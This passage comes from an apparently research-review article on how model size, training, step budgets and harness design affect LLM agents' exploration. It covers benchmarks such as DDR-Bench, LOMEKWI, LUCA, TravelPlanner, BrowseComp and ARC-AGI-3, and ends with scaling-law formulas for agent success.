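Coverage fell for both small and large models as the grid grew. From the smallest grid to the largest, Mistral Large's lead over Mistral 7B rose from 33 points to 39, while Gemma 27B's lead over the 9B model fell from 18 points to 14. If we treat coverage as a success rate, the log-odds gaps on the three grids are 1.6, 2.3 and 1.7 for Mistral and 0.7, 1.2 and 0.7 for Gemma. Both gaps widen on the middle grid and then return to about where they began, so they give no evidence that larger models hold up better as the grid grows. Each grid size had only a few layouts,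 so the wider gaps on the middle grid may be due to chance.

The instructions also affected how much the models explored. With the original instructions, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B both finished the 7 × 7 grid with exploration gaps of about 70%. When Grams and colleagues told agents to look for anything new, without mentioning the points, the gaps fell to 57% and 26%. They take the remaining gaps as a sign that small models have built-in limits, but rewording the instructions removed more than half of Gemma 9B's gap and left it smaller than the 44% the 27B model had with the original instructions.

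### Where size helps

The 9B and 27B Gemma models explored equally widely with 10 coloured buttons, but the 27B model explored far more of the rooms in Treasure Rooms. One difference is that the button task's prompt names every button, so the agent can see what it hasn't tried by comparing a short list with a short history. In Treasure Rooms, the agent has to work out from a long record of earlier episodes which doors it never opened and where they lead.

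The other tasks fit this pattern fairly well. In TreeSearch, the harness lists the available points, and larger GPT-5 models had no advantage. In MaxSatSearch, the agent gets no list of the 32,768 possible settings and has to come up with ones that differ enough from those it has tried. Larger GPT-5 models did better on this task. Size may therefore help an agent keep track of what it has tried and think of something different, but do little to make it give up an option that still seems to be working well.

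This explanation is tentative because it rests on a few artificial tasks and old models. The tasks also differ in restarts. Treasure Rooms sends the agent back to the start 20 times, so a bad route wastes one episode, whereas a bad branch in TreeSearch can use up the whole budget. Larger models may explore more only when something else stops them from continuing down the same path.

If larger models do better because they keep better track of what they have explored, a harness that keeps track for the agent should help small models most. JafariRaviz and colleagues tried a similar approach, periodically replacing the agent's history with a summary that included what the agent had left unexplored. With six summaries in 48 queries, Qwen2.5-7B's score on HillSearch rose from 0.33 to 0.62. They did not test the summaries with a larger model, so it is unclear whether the gap between small and large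 models would have narrowed.

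## Exploration when the agent must set its own course

In every task so far, the agent knew what it was looking for, whether a page, a prize or the highest point on a curve. An analyst who opens a company's accounts for the first time often has no such target, and has to decide which figures to examine and, later, whether anything worth finding is left. A larger model might be better at making these decisions, or only at carrying them out.

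### Databases without a question

*Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced DDR-Bench, in which agents investigate a database without being given a question. An agent receives an instruction such as "Start analysing the user with userid=2048", a short description of each table, and tools for querying the database and running Python. It notes what it has learned after each round of queries, continues for as many rounds as it chooses, and then writes a report.

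| Database | Contents | Cases | Facts on the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Hospital records | 100 patients | 774 |
| GLOBEM | Walking, sleep, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth data | 91 people | 435 |
| 10-K | Company accounts | 100 companies | 849 |

The checklist comes from material that the agent never sees, such as doctors' notes, psychological surveys and the text of annual reports. GPT-5 mini turned this material into separate facts, and more than fifty experts checked that an agent could infer each one from the database. One fact might be a patient's main diagnosis, and another whether someone's depression improved during the study. GPT-5 mini then counts how many of the facts an agent's findings support.

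A fixed checklist leaves out other useful discoveries, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini compare models on findings that matched nothing on the list. The ranking was much the same. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest, averaging 47.7%, and no other model reached 40%.

To test how much the missing question mattered, the researchers turned each fact into a question and put it to Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Its accuracy on company accounts rose from 45.6% to 70.6%, which means much of the difficulty there was deciding what to look for, though some of the gain may come from concentrating on one fact at a time. On hospital records, accuracy rose only from 16.8% to 27.1%, so the agent usually failed even when it knew what to find. On GLOBEM, accuracy fell slightly.

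### Ten times the parameters, less than 3% more accuracy

Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and found that even a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by less than 3%. In several settings a smaller model beat a larger one. Versions of the 7B and 14B models with longer context windows did not do consistently better or explore for more rounds.

Newer models with few active parameters did better than Qwen2.5 models. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-Next, which uses 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, explored hospital records and company accounts for more rounds. On GLOBEM they took about as many rounds but scored higher. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents learn to investigate mainly through training aimed at reasoning and acting, and that size alone does little. Qwen3-Next is weak evidence for this because its total size is large. Qwen3-4B is small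 in both total and active parameters, and its average of 25.0% was still higher than that of any Qwen2.5 model.

The Qwen2.5 models had no training designed for agents, and all of them averaged about 21% or less. Size might only start to help once a model has learned to keep investigating. Low scores also leave less room for a gap between model sizes, but this floor effect is probably not the whole explanation, because a rise from 17% to 20% is a log-odds gap of only 0.2, compared with about 0.7 between the 4B and 27B browser agents in the Fara-1.5 experiments.

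The gap is harder to see on GLOBEM. Its checklist questions have three possible answers (better, worse or unchanged), so random guessing would score about 33%. The weakest models scored between 22% and 29%, and even the best scored only about 42%, so the results can hardly show differences in ability among weak models.

The benchmark also includes two Qwen3 models that differ greatly in total size. The table shows the share of facts that each supported in its notes after each round and in its final report.

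| Database | Notes, Qwen3-4B | Notes, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Report, Qwen3-4B | Report, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 16.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 18.2% |
| GLOBEM | 26.2% | 35.6% | 27.6% | 37.0% |
| 10-K | 40.9% | 42.3% | 19.9% | 14.1% |

The 30B model has more than seven times as many total parameters as the 4B model but led by only 3 points overall, and most of that lead came from GLOBEM. The 4B model wrote better reports on company accounts. GPT-5 mini also scored close to GPT-5.2 (34.6% against 37.1%), though their sizes are unknown and GPT-5 mini wrote the checklist and did the marking. So the small gap is not unique to Qwen2.5. But the 30B model uses fewer parameters per token than the 4B model, so comparing them cannot show what happens when both total and active size grow in models trained as agents.

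### Where the agents looked

A database is made up of fields, such as a patient's heart rate or a company's debt. Liu and colleagues measured each agent's coverage of these fields. They also measured how evenly it spread its attention, using a quantity called normalised entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) / log₂ n

Here n is the number of different fields the agent read, and each p is the share of its reads that went to a given field. Suppose an agent makes 40 reads across four fields. If it reads each field ten times, its entropy is 1. If it reads one field 37 times and the others once each, its entropy is 0.25.

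Agents supported more facts when they read a fair share of the fields and returned often to some of them. Claude and GPT models did this fairly consistently from case to case, while GLM's behaviour varied widely. Qwen and Gemini models tended to read few fields and spread their reads evenly among them, which Liu and colleagues interpret as exploring too narrowly and without focus.

The second half of that interpretation is less certain, because short investigations can produce high entropy by themselves. An agent that reads four fields once each and then stops also has an entropy of 1. It may have had a clear idea of what mattered and given up before acting on it.

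### Deciding when to stop

In the footbridge example, the agent can stop when it has found an engineer who fits the question and a page that names the university. An agent without a question has no such stopping point, so it has to estimate whether more queries would find anything useful, without knowing what it has missed.

Agents often stopped too early on DDR-Bench. Liu and colleagues examined 206 facts that agents had missed and attributed 58% of the failures to insufficient exploration. Some agents found relevant data but did not analyse it deeply enough. Others never reached the right tables or fields, mainly because they stopped too soon. Stronger models tended to continue for more rounds without prompting. They made some of their most valuable discoveries late, when they moved from broad queries to testing specific ideas.

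A few runs by models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.6 instead got stuck trying to fix failed queries, and the researchers ended them after 100 rounds.

Liu and colleagues gave Qwen models the first part of an investigation and measured the probability that they would end it there. For Qwen3 and Qwen3-Next, this probability rose steadily as the investigation went on, while for Qwen2.5 it went up and down. Accumulated evidence therefore seems to make the newer models more likely to stop, but they could still stop long before finding most of the facts.

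More rounds do not guarantee a better report either. When the researchers made Qwen3-Next reason longer in each round, it cut its investigations of company accounts from 28 rounds to 12. The share of facts supported by its notes fell from 45.6% to 36.4%, but the share supported by its final reports rose from 31.1% to 37.3%. In the longer investigations, the agent found many facts that it left out of the report. A good stopping point therefore depends partly on how much more information the model can use.

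### A shortcut that larger models take less often

An agent can also choose a poor method and keep to it. *LOMEKWI* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether agents would discover a useful tool that nobody had told them about. In its game, an agent must open 9 to 11 locked doors. Examining a door takes one action and produces a shard and a key to a random door. The key may duplicate one the agent already has, and the shard is one of two to four types. One particular pair of shards makes a machine that supplies the key to any door.

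The agent can ignore the shards and keep examining doors until it has every key, which the researchers call grinding. With n doors, this takes an average of

n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) + n

actions, where the last n are for using the keys. For ten doors the total is about 39. The budget is 20% higher, at 47 actions, which gives an agent that only grinds about an 81% chance of winning. Building the machine is more reliable. With four types of shard, an agent that sets aside enough actions for every possible combination and for opening the doors still has a 99% chance of collecting all the shards in time.

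Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues split the success rate, S, into four parts:

S = C × R × E + G

C, or curiosity, is the chance that the agent collects the shards it needs. R, or recognition, is the chance that it then builds the machine. E, or efficiency, is the chance that it wins after building. G is the chance that it wins without building. In an invented example, a larger model can win far more often while recognising the opportunity half as often:

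| Model | Curiosity | Recognition | Efficiency | Wins without the machine | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 60% | 60% | 10% | 39% |
| Large | 95% | 30% | 90% | 45% | 71% |

The researchers found this pattern in two families, with 180 games per model. Success, curiosity and efficiency generally rose with size, apart from a dip in efficiency for the middle Qwen3.5 model, while recognition fell. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine less often than Claude Haiku 4.5, and the 27B Qwen3.5 model built it less often than the 4B one. (Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models, so the researchers assumed that Opus is larger than Sonnet and Sonnet larger than Haiku.)

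The fall does not begin with the smallest models. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues left Qwen3.5 2B and three Qwen2.5 models out of the comparison because these models built the machine so rarely. A capable model may also collect most of the keys before it has the right shards, and by then the machine is of little use.

The game is also small enough that an agent can ignore the machine and still win about four times out of five by grinding. By the researchers' formulas, grinding through 100 doors would take about 619 actions on average, while building with four types of shard would take at most about 212. They did not test games of that size, so it is unknown whether larger models would look for the machine when they needed it more.

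### Why capable models leave tools untried

Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues isolated recognition in a second experiment, which gave agents long-division problems to solve. An agent could do the arithmetic itself or try 4 to 20 tools with meaningless names. One tool would give the answer and the others would return "no result". Since nothing distinguished the tools, the researchers scored each run once for every tool, treating each in turn as the one that worked. Recognition here is therefore the share of the tools an agent tried, or its coverage.

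| Qwen3.5 model | Average tool calls | Tools tried | Tools tried when told that one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 3.1 | 29% | 42% |
| 4B | 1.0 | 10% | 28% |
| 9B | 0.5 | 5% | 24% |
| 27B | 0.2 | 2% | 60% |

The success rate rose from 46% for the 2B model to 88% for the 27B model. The larger model solved 157 of 180 problems by hand, so it had little reason to try tools described only as possibly helpful. Its low recognition looks more like a sensible choice than a lack of ability, especially as it tried most of the tools once it was clear that one of them worked.

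Qwen3-32B tried only 6% of the tools even though it solved none of its 180 problems by hand, while the 8B model from the same family tried 93%. When told that one tool worked, the 32B model tried 85%, so it was evidently able to search but did not detect that it needed to. The two models' post-training differs, which might explain some of the gap and also complicates the HST-Bench results. Both models also ran with their reasoning mode switched off.

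Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues conjecture that the fall in recognition may be the first half of a U-shaped curve, and that still larger models would start looking for tools again. Small models try tools because they can't do the task themselves. Medium-sized models, they suggest, overestimate what they can do alone, while the largest try a tool as a precaution because it takes little effort. The last column of the table shows this U shape, but only because the prompt told the models that one of the tools worked. Without that hint, none of the three Qwen families recovered at its largest size. The conjecture is reasonable, but the experiments give little reason to expect a reversal when agents have to work out for themselves that a shortcut may exist.

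### From 20 genes to 1,280

Unlike these two studies, *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) made the space to explore much larger. It used simulated organisms whose genes affect one another. An agent can block or boost genes and observe the effect on three traits. It then has to predict what will happen when two particular genes change together. The genes and traits have invented names, so knowledge of real biology doesn't help.

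The researchers increased the number of genes from 20 to 1,280 while keeping the other difficulty settings the same. The table shows the share of traits that each model predicted to within 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Genes | Experiments allowed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Qwen 3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 | 91.7% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| 160 | 191 | 98.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 66.7% |
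| 640 | 739 | 92.6% | 91.7% | 81.7% | 65.0% |
| 1,280 | 1,471 | 98.3% | 81.7% | 78.3% | 63.3% |

These scores make the weaker models look better than they are, because usually only one of the three traits changes. A program that always predicts no change scores about 67% without running any experiments. GPT-4o did no better than that once the network had 40 genes. If the other models got the two unchanged traits right, then Sonnet predicted the changed trait correctly about 95% of the time with 1,280 genes, DeepSeek 45% and Qwen 35%. Each figure rests on only about 20 predictions.

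With 640 genes, Sonnet and DeepSeek had almost the same accuracy, although Sonnet had tested 526 genes (82% of the network) and DeepSeek 16 (2.5%). DeepSeek ran about 30 experiments whatever the size of the network. Sonnet ran more as the network grew, reaching about 220 with 1,280 genes. Those experiments tested 61% of the genes, so Sonnet must have changed several at once. Both models stopped with most of their budget unused.

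Gogleva and colleagues take the result at 640 genes as a sign that well-chosen experiments matter more than broad exploration. A simpler explanation may be that DeepSeek saved experiments for the prediction stage, as the instructions told agents to do, and tested the two genes in each prediction task once it knew which they were. Sixteen genes chosen at random from 640 would almost never include both. If DeepSeek did wait, a larger network did not require much more searching, and thorough exploration beforehand was largely unnecessary.

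The experiment can't show how model size affects exploration, because the four models come from four developers and GPT-4o is much older than the others. The budget also grows with the network, so an agent can always test every gene once, whereas in a harder search the number of options would grow faster than the number of tries. Claude Opus 4.6 might have allowed a comparison with Sonnet, but on the largest networks it used up its output limit on reasoning before running an experiment. Gogleva and colleagues have since fixed software faults that affected some results, so the exact figures may change.

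Opus and Sonnet both completed the tests with 20 genes. On healthy organisms of medium difficulty, each tested every gene, and Opus scored 90.0% to Sonnet's 87.5%. In another test, agents had to identify a fault in a diseased organism and then repair it. At medium difficulty, both models always repaired the organism, but Opus averaged 55% for identifying the fault and Sonnet 35%. That difference could be luck, because the test used only 20 organisms.

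The agents often found the right evidence but failed to use it. In eight of the organisms, an external signal was stuck on, which can look the same as a faulty gene. An agent can tell the two apart by activating the signal and seeing whether anything changes. Across the seven models tested, agents ran this experiment in 36 of 56 attempts, but only one attempt earned any credit for the diagnosis, and it received half a mark.

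## What training, more steps and newer models change

In *LUCA*'s diagnosis test, agents often ran the right experiment and then drew the wrong conclusion from it. A developer could respond by using a larger model, training the model more, allowing the agent more steps or switching to a newer model of the same size. The last three may make a larger model unnecessary, or they may work well only if the model is already large enough.

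### Teaching small models to search

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba, built a search agent called AgentFounder by adding a training stage between pretraining and post-training. In this stage the model still learns to predict the next token, but the roughly 300 billion tokens of text include many plans, tool calls and decisions. Language models wrote much of this text. Given a question, a model would write a plan and a first tool call without running the call, so the researchers could produce many examples without paying for searches.

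The 1B, 4B and 30B versions of AgentFounder averaged 20.4%, 32.7% and 48.9% on a set of search benchmarks. The 30B version beat DeepSeek-V3.1 (43.0%), and even the 4B version beat Kimi K2 (29.6%), which has about 250 times as many parameters.

A small model can therefore beat a much larger one without the same training. But among the AgentFounder models, each increase in size still added 12 to 16 points. Testing whether the training replaces size would require training DeepSeek-V3.1 on the same 300 billion tokens.

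The 30B model uses only 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 4B model, so its 16-point lead probably comes from its larger total size. On DDR-Bench, Qwen3's 30B model led the 4B model by only 3 points. The benchmarks differ, but the contrast fits the idea that size helps more once a model has learned to keep searching.

Three versions of the 30B model show how much training can change at a fixed size.

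| Version of Qwen3-30B-A3B | BrowseComp | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's general-purpose release | 0.5% | 35.9% |
| Fine-tuned on examples that include searches | 28.6% | 71.8% |
| Same fine-tuning after the extra stage | 39.9% | 72.8% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. The extra stage added 11 points on BrowseComp and almost nothing on GAIA, although it added as much as 6 points on GAIA when the fine-tuning used different data.

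### Can a 35B agent match a trillion parameters?

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports that its trained model, Agents-A1, matches trillion-parameter models on long tasks. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on about 100,000 runs that averaged 45,000 tokens. They then trained specialist models for different kinds of task and used them to train Agents-A1, a single model, by scoring its attempts token by token.

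| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-35B | Agents-A1 (35B) | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 (questions with conflicting search results) | 41.4% | 56.4% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| GAIA | 59.8% | 96.0% | 80.6% | 98.1% |
| BrowseComp | 61.0% | 75.5% | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| MLE-Bench-Lite (machine-learning competitions) | 24.2% | 43.9% | 62.1% | 63.6% |

The gains from training are large, but the claim is only partly true. Agents-A1 beat both of the larger models on six of 16 benchmarks. On three of those six, all science benchmarks, Agents-A1 had tools and the larger models did not. It trailed both models on BrowseComp, and by 18 to 20 points on MLE-Bench-Lite, where an agent can work on each competition for up to 12 hours.

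The researchers suggest that the engineering tasks require an agent to hold on to its goal, remember past decisions and avoid repeating experiments. In Treasure Rooms, larger models seemed better at keeping track of what they had tried. Training may therefore be a weaker substitute for size on the longest tasks, though two benchmarks can't establish this.

Agents-A1 was also trained on runs from other "strong models", which the paper does not name. If these were larger, the small model is cheap to use partly because someone else had already paid to develop them.

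### Why training may need a capable model to start with

In GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, often eight, and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. If the only reward is for success and all eight attempts fail, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from the task. With a chance p of success per attempt, at least one of the eight succeeds with probability

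1 − (1 − p)^8

In eight independent attempts at a task, a model has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once if its success rate per attempt is 10%, an 8% chance if the rate is 1%, and a 0.8% chance if it is 0.1%. A small model that almost never succeeds therefore learns much less from the same practice.

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to find successes that ordinary attempts miss. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy. The software makes the wording of the strategy more random than the rest of the text, and sometimes shows the model a failed strategy so that it can write a different one. Adding randomness to the actions themselves often changes little. On a phone, for example, the agent may tap the same button in slightly different places.

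Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B solved 69% of a set of hard programming problems used for training at least once in 2,048 attempts. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it solved 64% in a single attempt, so training had mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. When training also used the strategies, it reached 73%, so it must have learned to solve some problems it had failed in all 2,048 attempts. Training with the strategies also beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 7 to 17 points on new tasks in four different environments.

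To test the effect of size, Szot and colleagues selected 144 programming problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 256 attempts, then trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters on them. The strategies helped the two larger models, but the smallest scored close to zero with or without them. They conclude that a model must already be able to produce different strategies and use them. This is plausible, but they trained each size only once, and the problems they chose were too hard even for the 4B model, which is almost seven times as large as the smallest. The 0.6B model might have improved on easier problems.

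### The same training at three sizes

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on TravelPlanner, a simulation in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and writes an itinerary. The itinerary succeeds only if it meets every requirement, such as the budget, and contains nothing made up. To give the models a better start, the researchers first fine-tuned them on 1,198 successful runs by a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. They then applied reinforcement learning with 1,000 other requests, using a reward that gave partial credit for each requirement met.

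| Stage | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |

Reinforcement learning multiplied the odds of success by between six and seven at every size tested, so it helped the smaller and larger models about equally and did not remove the advantage of size. The 7B model's lead over the 1.5B model grew from 13 points to 30, but the log-odds gap between them stayed at 1.2. With three other rewards, the final log-odds gap was between 0.9 and 1.2.

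The trained 1.5B model scored more than twice as high as the much larger Kimi K2.5, which did not have this training and completed fewer than 15% of the tasks. For a company with one well-defined task, a small trained model could be the better choice. But the skill may not carry over to other tasks. After reinforcement learning with the reward used in the table, the 7B model's average on seven sets of search questions fell from 41.9% to 36.7%. A reward with less partial credit avoided this drop.

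Wu and colleagues also tried two training methods that encourage exploration. One discards tasks on which every attempt earned the same reward, and the other starts extra attempts from points where the model is uncertain. These raised the 1.5B model's success rate from 30% to about 37%, made little difference at 3B, and lowered the 7B model's from 63% to 58%. The researchers conclude that weaker models need such methods more.

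This seems to contradict Szot and colleagues, whose strategy method helped only the larger models. The two results are compatible if the kind of exploration matters. In TravelPlanner, every model already succeeded sometimes after fine-tuning, so making better use of varied attempts was enough. The strategy method requires a model to think of new ideas for problems it has never solved, and a very small model may not have any that work.

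The example runs in TravelPlanner averaged only nine tool calls, so the study does not show whether training helps as much on longer searches. When Ziomek and colleagues trained a 7B model on Wikipedia routes, it improved a lot on short routes but little on longer ones.

### Letting an agent run for longer

Letting a small model take more steps may also make up for its size, especially since each step takes little compute. Whether the extra steps help depends on how the agent uses them.

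*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which agents discover hidden rules by experimenting. In one environment, the agent walks around a grid with five kinds of letter, each of which affects its points or energy in a fixed but unknown way. In another, it crosses alien organisms to work out how they inherit traits. The agent then describes the rules. In the grid environment, each letter's rule is worth 20 points out of 100.

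Luo and colleagues tested GLM-4.5 with limits of 25 to 150 steps. Its average score on the grid task peaked at 7.30 with a limit of 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150. On the genetics task, it did best with the smallest limit, 25 steps. They conclude that adding steps alone does not reliably help.

The fall on the grid is too small to support a strong conclusion. Each setting had 32 runs, and the difference is about one fewer correct rule in total. The harness may also have hurt performance. It kept only the latest 200 messages, and with the largest limit the agent made about 250 tool calls, so it had probably lost its earliest observations. Luo and colleagues got better results by clearing the history whenever it grew too long and telling the agent to reread its notes.

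The paper also varied the number of hidden rules on the grid from one to five, with no limit on steps. The share of rules GLM-4.5 identified fell from 34.4% to 5.6%, which the paper presents as evidence that task length is the main obstacle. But the number of rules the model found hardly changed.

| Hidden rules | Share identified | Average number identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 0.34 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 0.28 |
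| 3 | 9.4% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 7.0% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 0.28 |

(The last column is the share multiplied by the number of rules.) The agent found roughly one rule in every three or four runs, however many rules there were. Perhaps one kind of rule was easy and the others were too hard, or perhaps the agent stopped looking once it had a partial explanation. Either would make the percentages fall as rules were added, even if the agent's ability did not decline over a long task.

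*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested longer runs on search, programming and other tasks. Whenever an agent tried to finish, the harness prompted it to continue until its text reached a set length. Scores usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the last statistically significant gain came when the length was raised to 112,000 tokens.

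The researchers attribute the plateau partly to the growing history, which can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. Some answers may have changed from right to wrong by chance, because the agent started over at each length. Summarising progress or getting feedback from GPT-5 did not remove the plateau, though the feedback raised scores.

Li and colleagues left out methods that shrink the history. These methods matter a great deal, since a better way of managing text kept Qwen3.8-Max's success almost level in the largest LOCA-bench environments. The plateau is therefore better evidence about the effect of accumulating text than about the effect of taking more steps.

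Neither study isolates the effect of model size. On GSM-Agent, GPT-5 gained much more from extra rounds than weaker models did. This suggests that the benefit of extra steps depends on a model's ability at least as much as extra steps make up for a lack of it.

### Making several attempts

An agent can also start again instead of continuing. In Li and colleagues' tests, going from one attempt to four raised the share of tasks solved at least once by about half. The gain can be much larger with more attempts. On BrowseComp, AgentFounder's 30B model correctly answered 31.5% of questions in one attempt and 75.8% in at least one of 16.

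But a user wants one answer, so an agent that makes several attempts has to pick one. Li and colleagues had models judge each attempt, compare attempts in pairs or take the most common answer. All three methods fell well short of always picking a correct attempt when there was one, and some got worse as the number of attempts rose. GPT-5 generally judged the attempts less accurately than the models that had made them did.

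This limits how far a small model can make up for its size by making more attempts. A 7B model can make about ten attempts with the computation a 70B model needs for one of the same length. If the ten answers all differ and one is right, the small model still has to identify it. That should be easier when each answer can be checked against the clues, as in the footbridge question, than when the task is to write a report.

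### BrowseComp from 2025 to 2026

Newer models have improved on all of this very quickly. In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 30.0% on BrowseComp, the best result Su and colleagues listed for an open-weight model other than their own. By June 2026, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 were all at 83% or 84%, and the best results are now above 90%. (The rise is smaller if it starts from commercial systems, since OpenAI's Deep Research had already scored 51.5% by then.)

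Two lines of models of roughly constant size show that much of this progress did not come from adding parameters.

| Developer | Total parameters | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 30 to 35 billion | Qwen3-30B-A3B: 0.5% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: 67.9% |
| Moonshot | About 1 trillion | Kimi K2: 14.1% | Kimi K2.6: 83.2% |

The 35B model of 2026 scored far higher than the trillion-parameter model of 2025. Within each year, the larger model led by 14 points in 2025 and 15 in 2026, so size may still matter among models of the same generation. However, the models come from different developers, and Qwen3's 0.5% is only about six correct answers.

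Some of the rise probably has little to do with better searching. Kimi K2.6 scored 83.2% in its developer's test but 62.4% when Fan and colleagues ran it for *LiveBrowseComp*, so the test setup can change a score by about 20 points. Their tests without tools showed that stored knowledge also helps.

### Games with unknown rules

Agents can rely less on memory in ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes as a test of whether agents can adapt to new interactive environments. The agent gets a simple visual game without being told the rules or the goal. It has to try actions, see what they do, work out the goal and reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%.

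| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, is the source for the September score on the standard setup. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports both September scores. Zvi Mowshowitz published the November scores in two posts about the new models.

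These results show that language models can explore. An agent could not score 79% on games with unknown rules just by repeating what had worked before or recalling facts from its training. GPT-5's failure to turn back on TreeSearch and GLM-4.5's low scores on UltraHorizon are results for particular models in particular harnesses, so they don't establish a permanent limit. The newer models may still explore inefficiently, or miss things in a space as large as the web, but showing that now requires testing them.

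The rise does not show that larger models explore better. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes of these models, and training methods and other factors also changed. GPT-6 Astra's run on the standard setup also cost $26,000, so its score took a lot of test-time compute.

GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher in OpenAI's harness than in the standard one, with no change in its parameters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed its history when it became too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness.

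This fits the result from JafariRaviz and colleagues, whose 7B model explored better when given summaries of what it had not yet tried. Each of these comparisons used the same model throughout, so it is unclear whether such a harness narrows the gap between small and large models. Testing this would require running several sizes from one model family in both kinds of harness.

One result also suggests that a high score does not require a model from one of the leading companies. Tufa Labs' winning entry in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It is open source and can run offline, so it is probably much smaller than GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The competition may have used different games, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

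## Whether scaling laws predict agent performance

Running models of several sizes through long searches is expensive, and outsiders can't do it for the strongest models, whose sizes are secret. A formula that predicted an agent's success from pretraining loss would help, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published their loss curves. Researchers have recently fitted several formulas to agent performance, but most use training data, time or tokens as the variable rather than model size.

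### From loss to a finished task

A larger model has a lower loss, which should make each step more accurate and so help the model complete more tasks. *Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes this reasoning as equations. Loss falls with model size as in the pretraining scaling law, an S-shaped curve converts loss into the chance of applying a skill correctly, and a task requires several skills in sequence. The S-shaped curve is a convenient assumption, and the prediction for a whole task depends heavily on how steep the curve is.

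Suppose a small model gets 95% of steps right, so it completes 8% of 50-step tasks. Suppose also that a model ten times as large has a loss 0.1 lower. The table shows how the larger model would do if the lower loss raised the log-odds of a correct step by a little or a lot.

| Gain in log-odds per step | Larger model's step accuracy | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95.9% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 97.7% | 31% |
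| 1.65 | 99.0% | 61% |

The pretraining law predicts the fall of 0.1 but not which row applies, so the larger model might complete slightly more tasks than the smaller one or nearly eight times as many.

Even a carefully measured scaling curve could fail to predict an agent's performance. Loss is an average over all text, so it hardly changes if a model forgets one obscure engineer, but that gap could make the agent fail the footbridge question unless a search tool supplies the missing fact. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but tool use comes largely from post-training, as the versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B showed on BrowseComp. An agent can also read every page it opens correctly but never open the right one, a failure of exploration that step accuracy doesn't capture. Changing the harness can also change the result with the same model, as it did for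 Qwen3.8-Max on LOCA-bench.

Step accuracy may not stay constant during a task either. In the model proposed by *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), each step adds text to the context, and the error rate ε depends on the amount of text, c, and on how much the model may think, b. The success rate S over L steps is then

ln S = ln(1 − ε(c₁, b)) + … + ln(1 − ε(c_L, b))

If ε never changes, this reduces to the horizon formula. If ε starts at 1% and rises by 0.02 percentage points with each step, success is 47% over 50 steps and 13% over 100, compared with 61% and 37% if ε stays at 1%. Two models with the same accuracy on short tests could therefore have very different horizons if one model's error rate rises more slowly as the context grows.

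### Apple's law for training data

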